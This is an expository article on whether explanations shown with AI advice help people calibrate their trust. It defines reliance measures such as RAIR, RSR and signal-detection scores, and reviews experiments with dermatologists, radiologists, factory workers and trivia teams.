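# AI explanations and calibrated trust in AI recommendations

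## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Calibrated trust in an AI system is trust that matches how good the system's advice is. The idea comes from the study of automation in cockpits, power plants and factories. Researchers now apply it wherever an AI system gives advice (a recommendation, a prediction or an answer) and a person makes the final decision. The advice is usually right but sometimes wrong, so the person does best by following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Many designers hope that showing an explanation with the advice will help people tell the difference. The evidence is mixed. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) compared five earlier studies of explanations and found improvement, harm and no effect among the results.

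A dermatologist might have to decide from a photograph whether to order a biopsy of a mole. She thinks the mole is benign, but an AI system trained on thousands of labelled photographs predicts that it is malignant. She can order the biopsy or stay with her own reading, and a mistake would mean either a missed cancer or needless surgery. Twenty dermatologists made decisions of this kind about 24 photographs in one of the ten datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled in *Beyond AI advice*.

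A doctor's trust in an AI system is her attitude towards it, meaning how much she expects it to help her reach a correct diagnosis when she has something to lose if it is wrong. Her reliance is whether she follows its advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, such as ordering a biopsy of a benign mole because the system predicted it was malignant. Underreliance is rejecting right advice, such as sending a patient home when the system correctly predicted that the mole was malignant. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, though she cannot know which it is when she decides.

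### Trust as an attitude

The separation of attitude from action owes much to Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which started from cases of both too much and too little trust. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

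"Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior," Lee and See write. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

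Lee and See say that well-placed trust has three properties: calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the dermatologist works with one system that is right 65% of the time and another that is right 95% of the time, and trusts them about equally, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or situation. With high functional specificity, she trusts different functions of the system to different degrees. For example, she may trust its reading of moles on the back more than its reading of marks under a fingernail. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes with the system's capability from one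 situation to the next, for example dropping when the photograph is blurred.

Calibrated trust in an AI system gives a user little help in judging its advice about a particular mole. If the system is right in 80% of cases and she believes exactly that, her trust in the system as a whole is calibrated, but she still can't tell whether this prediction is right. To decide well case by case, she needs to trust the system less when its advice is wrong, which requires the wrong cases to look different in some way. Schemmer and colleagues explain that if a system's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow the system if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never if it is less accurate. If the errors are systematic, a person who notices the pattern may do better with the AI than either would alone.

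A diagnostic cue is one that appears more often with right advice than with wrong advice, or the reverse. For example, blur in a photograph is diagnostic if the system does badly on blurred photographs. A consistency cue is agreement or conflict between statements, repeated answers, advisers or data sources, and it may or may not be diagnostic.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

Trust can match a system's quality by luck, so Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) define warranted trust by its cause in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They call a system trustworthy if it can keep a stated commitment, such as giving correct diagnoses or not discriminating by race. A person's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

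Their example is a polished interface. A well-funded company may build both an accurate model and a polished interface, so the two tend to occur together. But if the model got worse, a user who trusted the system because of its performance would stop trusting it, while one who trusted it because of its interface would not. Trust based on the interface is therefore unwarranted even when the model is excellent, although it does the user no harm in that case.

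The definition also suggests an experiment in which a researcher measures people's trust, changes how good the system is (by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right), and measures trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted. Researchers can run the same test on reliance, and most behavioural studies do a version of this when they compare reliance on right and wrong advice.

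Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires risk, a condition many experiments meet only weakly. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score knows and cares that a wrong score could lead to a default. A participant who answers a trivial question for a researcher, already knows the answer and loses nothing by a mistake is not trusting the AI, even if she reports on a questionnaire that she is. Experimenters usually create a stake with money. In the experiment with which Schemmer and colleagues introduced their measures, the bonus was 12 cents per correct decision, a much smaller stake than in a melanoma diagnosis.

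Warranted trust can rest on a system's reasoning, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, or on its outward performance, such as test results, which they call extrinsic trust. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor for citing respectable studies or for a long history of correct diagnoses. Explanations are mostly meant to build intrinsic trust, which requires the person to understand how the system really reasons and to already have some idea of what good reasoning in the task looks like. A lay reader may be able to follow every branch of a small medical decision tree and still be unable to judge whether the branches are right.

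### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is anything shown with the AI's advice to justify it or describe how the system reached it. The most common kind in older experiments is feature attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to the output. It appears as a heat map over the regions of a photograph that mattered most, or as highlighted words in a text. An example-based explanation shows similar cases with known outcomes, such as earlier moles with their laboratory results. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output, such as that the system would have predicted benign if the mole's border had been regular.

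Language models have made other kinds of explanation common. A written justification gives reasons in ordinary sentences. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. Sources are documents or links meant to support the system's statements, and a reader can open and check them. The verification cost is the time and effort that checking takes.

An explanation can give reasons why an answer is right, or it can describe how the system reached it. "The border is irregular and the mole has three colours" is a reason to suspect cancer, and a dermatologist can check it by looking at the mole. A heat map describes how the system reached its prediction. Suppose the bright patch on the map falls on a ruler beside the mole, because rulers appeared mostly next to suspicious lesions in the system's training photographs. The map may be accurate, but it gives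 the dermatologist no reason to think the mole is malignant, and it gives her a reason to ignore the prediction.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system reached its output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and neither guarantees that the advice is right. A system could base its prediction on the ruler and then produce a fluent paragraph about borders and colours. That paragraph would be plausible but unfaithful, though it would still contain a good reason for a biopsy if the border really were irregular. The dermatologist can compare the paragraph with the mole, but she has no independent view of the computation, so she can seldom tell whether the paragraph is faithful.

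### Rating scales, trial outcomes and ratios

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask participants how much they agree, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", one of the four items that Schemmer and colleagues used. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for the competent use of generative AI, covers two such scales, the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and scores on the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it. The review warns that a high or low score alone cannot show good judgment. To assess judgment, one has to know whether the person's trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and whether their action fits the risk.

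Behavioural measures start from single trials, each of which can end in one of four ways.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **Person rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Counting these outcomes shows how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Discrimination is the first rate minus the second. Someone who follows 90% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice has a discrimination of 70 percentage points. If they followed 90% of both, their discrimination would be zero, however high their final score.

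Simple following rates don't show whether advice influenced a decision. If the dermatologist already thinks that a mole is malignant and the system then predicts the same, she counts as having followed right advice, though it may have made no difference to her. To address this, Schemmer and colleagues use a sequential design, in which participants answer alone, see the advice and then answer again. They drop every trial in which the first answer and the advice agree. In a yes/no task, exactly one of the two is right in each remaining trial, and two ratios describe what participants do in these trials.

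Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which an initially wrong person switches to right advice:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{trials where the person starts wrong, the advice is right, and the person switches}}{\text{all trials where the person starts wrong and the advice is right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which an initially right person resists wrong advice:

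$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{trials where the person starts right, the advice is wrong, and the person does not switch}}{\text{all trials where the person starts right and the advice is wrong}}$$

Suppose the dermatologist starts out wrong on 20 moles that the system has right, and switches to the system's answer on 8 of them. Her RAIR is 0.4. She also starts out right on 10 moles that the system has wrong, and keeps her answer on 7, so her RSR is 0.7. Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and neither means much without the other, since a person who always switches scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR. Her rate of switching to wrong advice is 1 − RSR, so her discrimination on these contested trials is RAIR + RSR − 1, or 10 percentage points. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people use a system whose errors are lopsided, defines the same four outcomes and builds its measures from them.

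The pooled data of Berger and colleagues give an idea of typical values for these measures. They cover more than 41,000 decisions in diagnosing patients, detecting misinformation and deception, classifying reviews and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people disagreed with it in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, a discrimination of 14 points. They resisted wrong advice 80% of the time, but they also resisted right advice 66% of the time, so the 80% alone overstates how well they judged the advice.

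To separate judgment from stubbornness, Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method for describing how people tell a signal from noise. Call the rate of following right advice *H* and the rate of following wrong advice *F*. The method turns them into two numbers:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The first number, *d′*, measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. The second, *c*, measures the general tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality. It is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for those who tend to accept it. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, which indicate weak discrimination and a marked reluctance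 to change one's mind.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that the sequential design differs from many real jobs, where nobody makes a separate judgment before the AI's advice appears. They also note that people may cling to their first answer. If so, the design itself lowers RAIR. Schoeffer and colleagues instead use the concurrent design, in which the task and the advice appear together. This lets them measure how much people follow the advice and how well they choose, but not whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

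### Why higher accuracy does not show better calibration

Many experiments report only the share of correct final decisions, with and without an explanation. A worked example shows how little that number settles.

The task has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. The AI gives the right advice in 150 of 200 cases, or 75%. Without an explanation, people follow 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. With the explanation, these rates rise to 80% and 70%.

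| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 150) | 105 | 120 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 50) | 20 | 15 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 125 (62.5%) | 135 (67.5%) |
| Discrimination | 70 − 60 = 10 points | 80 − 70 = 10 points |

The explanation made people follow both right and wrong advice ten points more often. Discrimination therefore did not change, but accuracy rose by five points because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

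With *q* for the share of cases in which the AI is right, and *H* and *F* as before, the general rule is

$$\text{accuracy} = q \cdot H + (1-q)(1-F).$$

If an explanation raises *H* and *F* by the same amount *Δ*, accuracy changes by (2*q* − 1)*Δ*. At *q* = 0.75 the change is half of *Δ*, which gives the five points. At *q* = 0.5, when the AI is right half the time, the change is zero, and the same people would make correct decisions 55% of the time with or without the explanation. When *q* is below 0.5, the explanation lowers accuracy. A system with a good average might be right in only a quarter of cases on some unusual kind of lesion, and the accuracy of people's decisions on those cases would fall from 47.5% to 42.5%.

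Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when people cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they follow, as long as the AI does better than chance. Their expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's own. In the example, such people could reach 75% by following all the advice, compared with the 67.5% that people reached with the explanation.

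Accuracy can also hide an improvement. If an explanation lowered how often people followed right advice from 70% to 65%, and wrong advice from 60% to 45%, discrimination (the gap between the two rates) would double from 10 to 20 points. Correct decisions would stay at 62.5%, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no effect.

The result depends somewhat on the scale. The original explanation does produce a small gain in *d′*, from 0.27 to 0.32, because equal steps in percentage points are not equal steps on the normal curve. But *c* moves much further, from −0.39 to −0.68. On either scale, the change was mainly in people's willingness to follow the AI's recommendations.

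The additional correct decisions are real, and a user who only wants more right answers may be glad of them. But higher accuracy does not show better calibration, because the same explanation would have pushed her just as much towards a system no better than chance. She may have trusted a good system too little, and the push may have improved her calibration in Lee and See's overall sense, but the accuracy figure cannot establish that. Evidence of better calibration would have to show that people's trust or reliance varies with the quality of the advice, which is what Jacovi and colleagues test for.

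### When a rating stands in for behaviour

Studies also conflate trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed how researchers measure them. From 729 search results going back to 2018, it kept the 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance in behaviour. It excluded papers that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of answer. The measures still varied across the 22 studies. Sixteen reported accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 9 used relative self-reliance (RSR).

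Much of the confusion arises because researchers use "perceived trust" for what people report and "demonstrated trust" for what they do, then shorten both to "trust". *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that there is no agreed definition of appropriate trust and that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance. An early study defined trust calibration as the relation between how much users rely on a system and how reliable it is, which leaves out attitude. A finding that "explanations increased trust" may therefore mean that people gave higher ratings or that they followed more advice, but neither result shows that they followed the right advice.

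Researchers also name the outcomes differently. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views of reliance in the literature, and the same trial can get a different label under each. If a person starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, researchers who look only at final decisions count this as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the trial because the person would have been wrong anyway. If a person starts out wrong and switches to right advice, Schemmer and colleagues record correct AI reliance, while a third group, interested in how far technology dominates its users, records "beneficial over-reliance". Overreliance rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

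This matters because trust ratings and behaviour are only loosely related. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the correlations between the two and found them quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students reported low trust in AI systems but relied on them heavily, while the reverse was true for human experts. The interviews can show that trust and reliance diverge for some students, but not how often. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a similar result from a 1994 experiment, in which information about an early expert system improved people's sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

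Behavioural measures have gaps too. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers as participants, and 7 used a simulated AI. Most of the measures suit tasks with a single right answer that a person accepts or rejects. A chatbot's long reply can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and the review found little work on how to score what people do with such a reply.

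Some studies still measure reliance with ratings instead of behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) includes a ten-item questionnaire headed "Subjective reliance". Participants rate whether the AI system is honest, whether its developers had good intentions and whether they would feel comfortable acting on its information. These items measure beliefs, attitudes and intentions, so a participant could agree with all of them and still reject every answer the system gave.

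## The view that explanations let people tell good advice from bad

The most hopeful view is that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. On this view, wrong advice will come with worse reasons, so people who can see a system's reasons will follow more of its right advice and less of its wrong advice.

A question from a trivia tournament shows how this could work. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced players answered a question, read suggestions from two AI systems and then settled on a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and the team answered nitrogen. One AI system suggested carbon, with a stated confidence of 93%. Its explanation used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so a reader who redid the arithmetic would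 get 7, which is nitrogen. The team kept its answer, but the other AI system's agreement may have been enough to persuade them.

### Three premises

The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Explanations of right advice differ from explanations of wrong advice.
2. People can see the difference.
3. People act on it, following the advice when the explanation is good and rejecting it when the explanation is bad.

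There is some reason to believe each premise. A wrong answer usually comes from a mistake, such as a misread clue, and an explanation that shows how the system reached the answer may expose the mistake. People often have information about the task that the system lacks, so they may recognise the mistake when they see it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a person could check whether the advice breaks a basic rule of the task. Someone who wants the right answer also has an obvious reason to reject advice after finding a flaw in the argument for it.

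The view holds only if explanations differ between good and bad advice, people can recognise the difference, and they act on it. If a system writes an equally good paragraph about borders and colours for every mole, a dermatologist can't use it to tell good advice from bad. If its heat maps do differ but she can't read the difference, they don't help her either. If she notices that the map highlights a ruler but orders the biopsy anyway, to be safe, the explanation has not changed her decision.

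A small calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose that a share *a* of the explanations of wrong advice contain a flaw, and a share *b* of the explanations of right advice do. People see a flaw in a share *s* of the flawed explanations and imagine one in a share *f* of the sound ones. Whenever they think they have seen a flaw, their chance of following the advice drops by *r*. If the explanation has no other effect, it raises discrimination by

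$$(a-b)\,(s-f)\,r.$$

Each premise supplies one factor. Suppose that 60% of explanations of wrong advice have a flaw, compared with 10% of explanations of right advice. People spot half of the flaws, wrongly suspect 10% of the sound explanations, and become 40 points less likely to follow the advice when they suspect a flaw. The gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or eight points. The benefit may therefore be modest even when all three premises hold reasonably well, and there is none if any one of them fails completely.

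### From judging a system to judging its advice

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) is the best-known statement of this view. It argues that people usually know something about the subject and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this list with what she knows about the disease.

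Their method, LIME, produces feature attributions for any classifier. It makes many altered copies of an input, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and records what the classifier predicts for each copy. It then fits a simple model to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. In symbols, the explanation of an input *x* is

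$$\hat{g}_x = \arg\min_{g}\,\big[\,M_x(g) + C(g)\,\big].$$

Here *g* ranges over a family of simple models, *M* measures how badly *g* approximates the classifier near *x*, and *C* is a penalty for complexity. LIME highlights the words or patches with the largest weights in the chosen model.

Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether such explanations could expose it. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

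| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is striking, but the experiment was small and is now mainly of historical interest. Every student saw the photographs first without explanations and then with them. No comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from viewing them and answering the same questions a second time.

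The students were also judging the system as a whole, by whether it would work well in the real world. The classifier used snow both for the wolves it got right and for the husky it got wrong, so a highlighted patch of snow did not separate right predictions from wrong ones. The students gained better-calibrated trust in the system. They might later have used this to discriminate between individual predictions, by doubting "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow, but the experiment did not test that.

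The same is true of another test in the paper, in which online workers chose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. On held-out texts from the original collection, the first classifier scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. On websites from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The first had learned patterns peculiar to the collection, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts, almost always in atheist ones. Workers who saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side were good at picking the second, while anyone going by the scores on the held-out texts would have picked the first.

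One of the paper's own examples counts against the first premise. Google's Inception network classified a photograph of an acoustic guitar as an electric guitar, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues say that this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier, even though its top prediction is wrong, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. That may be a fair judgment of the network, but someone who has to decide what is in this photograph is given a sensible explanation for a wrong answer.

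### Randomized experiments on single decisions

The best evidence that explanations can help people tell good advice from bad comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. An AI system gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. The team randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heat map of the suspected defect. They then ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one lesion.

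| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 points |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 points |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 points |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 points |

As the hopeful view predicts, the factory workers followed more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect advice when they had heat maps. They took no longer with the maps, at about five seconds per board.

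With the heat maps, the radiologists followed right advice about ten points more often and wrong advice about seven points more often, so their discrimination rose by less than three points. On the signal detection scale, *d′* went from about 0.79 to 0.94 and *c* from about −0.20 to −0.45, so their willingness to follow the AI changed more than their discrimination did. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesions they caught and the share of clear X-rays they passed, rose from 79.1% to 83.8%. They caught 90.4% of the lesions with or without the heat maps, so all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The title's claim about performance holds in both experiments, but only the factory experiment clearly supports better discrimination.

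In the factory experiment, the AI's balanced accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 88.6% for workers who saw only its score and 96.3% for those who also saw the heat map. In the X-ray experiment, the AI's balanced accuracy was 82.2%, but it caught only 71.4% of the lesions, far fewer than the radiologists did. Both experiments compared two groups that had the AI's help, so neither measured how well the workers or radiologists would have done alone. The reported rates imply that the AI was wrong about only five images in each experiment. The figures for wrong advice therefore come from many people's reactions to very few mistakes, and a different five might have been easier or harder to spot.

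One possible reason the factory did so much better is that Senoner and colleagues gave every worker a reference picture of a faultless board, so a worker could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on a good one. If the AI had reacted to a speck of dust, the heat map might lead her to it. A shadow on an X-ray can't be compared with a reference picture in this way. Heat maps helped untrained online workers on the circuit-board task nearly as much as the factory workers, raising their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points compared with 7.7. This is slightly at odds with the idea that explanations work by drawing on what people already know about the subject. Senoner and colleagues caution that they tested only one kind of explanation, in visual inspection, and that defects and lesions were more common in their images than in real work.

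In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed skin lesions both with plain AI predictions and with predictions plus explanations. Their average balanced accuracy was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Balanced accuracy alone does not show whether they became better at spotting wrong advice.

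Schemmer and colleagues came closer to isolating people's ability to tell good advice from bad, because the AI in their experiment was right only half the time. Their 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with the AI's advice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the advice alone or the advice plus highlights, made using LIME, of the words that influenced the AI's prediction. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that each participant saw eight right and eight wrong predictions. Without the advice, participants were right about 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

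With the highlighted words, participants who started out wrong switched to right advice more often (RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%). Those who started out right resisted wrong advice about as often as they did without the highlighting (RSR was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it). Discrimination on these contested reviews therefore rose from 1.5 points to 8.3. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that participants did not simply follow more advice, since that would also have lowered RSR significantly.

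The data do not rule out such a fall in RSR. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from a drop of about ten points to a rise of about five, and a ten-point drop would cancel the whole gain in RAIR.

The accuracy figures are somewhat better evidence, because the AI was right half the time, so following its advice more often would not in itself have changed them. After seeing the advice, participants with highlighting improved on their first answers by 2.5 points, while those without it lost 1.6, a statistically significant difference. Part of that difference arose because the group with highlighting had started lower. Final accuracy was 56.3% with highlighting and 53.9% without, which was not a significant difference. The experiment therefore gives faint evidence that highlighting helped people tell good advice from bad, on a task that people can barely do.

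Schemmer and colleagues suspect that the highlighted words taught participants something about fake reviews. They compare this to a child who has only seen big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat until someone points to its face. If they are right, the explanation helped by giving people knowledge they lacked, which would explain why those who started out wrong benefited. An explanation that works this way would do much less to help people catch the AI's mistakes.

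### How explanations of right and wrong answers differ

None of these experiments tested the first two premises directly. The trivia tournament lets us examine those premises more closely, because Gor and colleagues recorded both the explanations and what the teams did with them. The 23 players worked with 16 AI systems built by outside participants in an open competition, and made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random from the two on offer and 81.7% for the teams' final answers.

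Teams gave up a wrong answer for a right one about 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. In one case, an AI with 95% confidence gave the same answer as the team, while a second AI, System 1, disagreed with 80% confidence. A player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because the citation came from the question itself. The team switched to System 1's answer, which was right.

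This is encouraging, but the systems wrote their own explanations, so these were not randomly assigned. A system that cites clues may also be a better system, or clues may be easier to cite on easier questions. The 12% also covers only teams whose first answer was wrong, so it doesn't measure whether teams could tell good advice from bad. A general readiness to switch would produce the same figure, and switching would usually have improved their answers, since the AI systems were more accurate than the teams' first answers. Explanations were also seldom the deciding factor. An experienced player who coded recordings of the discussions found that teams chose an answer because of its explanation in only 4.4% of the revised decisions that involved a real choice.

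Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether people chose its answer. How well the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy, and the coherence of its reasoning did so with 72%, which supports the first premise. Different features predicted people's choices, including whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%), how similar its meaning was to the question's (66%) and how many words the two shared (63%). These three were weak signs that the answer was right. Citing evidence from the question was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both correctness and people's choices.

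So the explanations did differ, and people mostly looked at the wrong differences. But the ratings of each explanation's understanding and coherence came from a language model, GPT-4o. If GPT-4o could answer a question correctly, it may have given lower ratings to explanations that led to a different answer. The ratings would then overstate how much a reader who didn't know the answer could have seen.

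Other work suggests that explanations help predict what a system will do, which is useful but doesn't always help a person judge whether the system is right. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models tried to predict how another model would behave, with and without that model's explanation of itself. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

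*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) connects the two more directly, using the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Claude 4.6 gave much more faithful explanations when its answer was right than when it was wrong. This gap was only a fifth as large when the prompt included worked examples, and ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA 3.1 showed almost no gap. Even a large gap satisfies the first premise but does little for the second, because readers can seldom tell whether an explanation is faithful.

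An explanation of wrong advice can still help when the person has also made a mistake. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* examined how lay people understand radiology reports. In cases that both the participants and the AI had got wrong, participants' judgments shifted to the correct one when they saw the explanation of the AI's wrong prediction. The trivia teams also found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither they nor the AI systems had it at first. RAIR and RSR leave out all such cases, so studies that rely on those two ratios miss a benefit that supports the hopeful view.

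A designer can also make the difference between right and wrong advice easier to see. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that links each number in its answer to the steps that produced it. In two randomized experiments with 90 people each, participants rated statements about the behaviour of online shoppers. When all the statements were right, participants who saw the steps gave them an average rating of 2.55 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.93 for those who saw no explanation. In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong, and participants who saw the steps rated these as less accurate than the other participants did. But the interface had already marked the wrong statements in red and highlighted the conflicting step, so participants did not have to find the errors themselves.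 They also did not have to act on their ratings.

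## The view that explanations persuade whether or not the advice is right

In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who saw heat maps followed more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Some researchers think explanations usually have this effect. In their view, people take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, so they become more willing to follow its advice. This includes wrong advice, which also comes with explanations.

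Under both this view and the hopeful one, explanations should make people follow right advice more often. The two views differ on wrong advice, which people should follow less often if explanations expose mistakes and more often if explanations persuade. An experiment can therefore distinguish the views only if its results include how often people followed wrong advice.

### Judging an explanation by its surface

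Checking an explanation takes work. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border and three colours has to examine the border, count the colours and consider how much each matters. It is much quicker to assume that the system is competent because its explanation is fluent, detailed and full of the right vocabulary. This shortcut often works with people, since someone who can explain a diagnosis at length has usually studied the subject.

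In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) describe the shortcut using dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. They argue that people who make many similar decisions, with little at stake in each and no quick feedback, have good reason to save effort. These people may treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent instead of examining what it says. They may also come to see the AI as a colleague who has reasoned its way to a decision and shares responsibility for it, which weakens their motive to check. But an explanation that mentions something they overlooked can have the opposite effect, because the conflict may make them stop and think.

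Judging by the surface does not have to be useless. Suppose that a share *u* of the explanations of right advice look convincing, that a share *v* of the explanations of wrong advice do, and that a convincing look raises people's chance of following the advice by *w*. People then follow right advice more often by *uw* and wrong advice more often by *vw*, so discrimination changes by

$$(u-v)\,w.$$

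Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Judging explanations by looks alone would still help readers somewhat if convincing explanations were more common with right advice. But if 90% of explanations look convincing whether the advice is right or wrong, and *w* is 20 points, people follow 18 points more of the right advice and 18 points more of the wrong advice. Discrimination doesn't change, though accuracy rises by nine points if the AI is right 75% of the time, as in the earlier worked example. The account also implies that even a meaningless explanation would persuade people if it looked like a real one.

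### Two early challenges to the hopeful view

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone had nearly always been more accurate than the people using it. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. When the AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will raise their accuracy.

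Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from an AI that classified 84% of them correctly. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI scored 65% on these questions, and people in a pilot study scored 67%. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME. For the LSAT questions, it was a written argument of up to two sentences. Workers who judged reviews earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by always following the AI.

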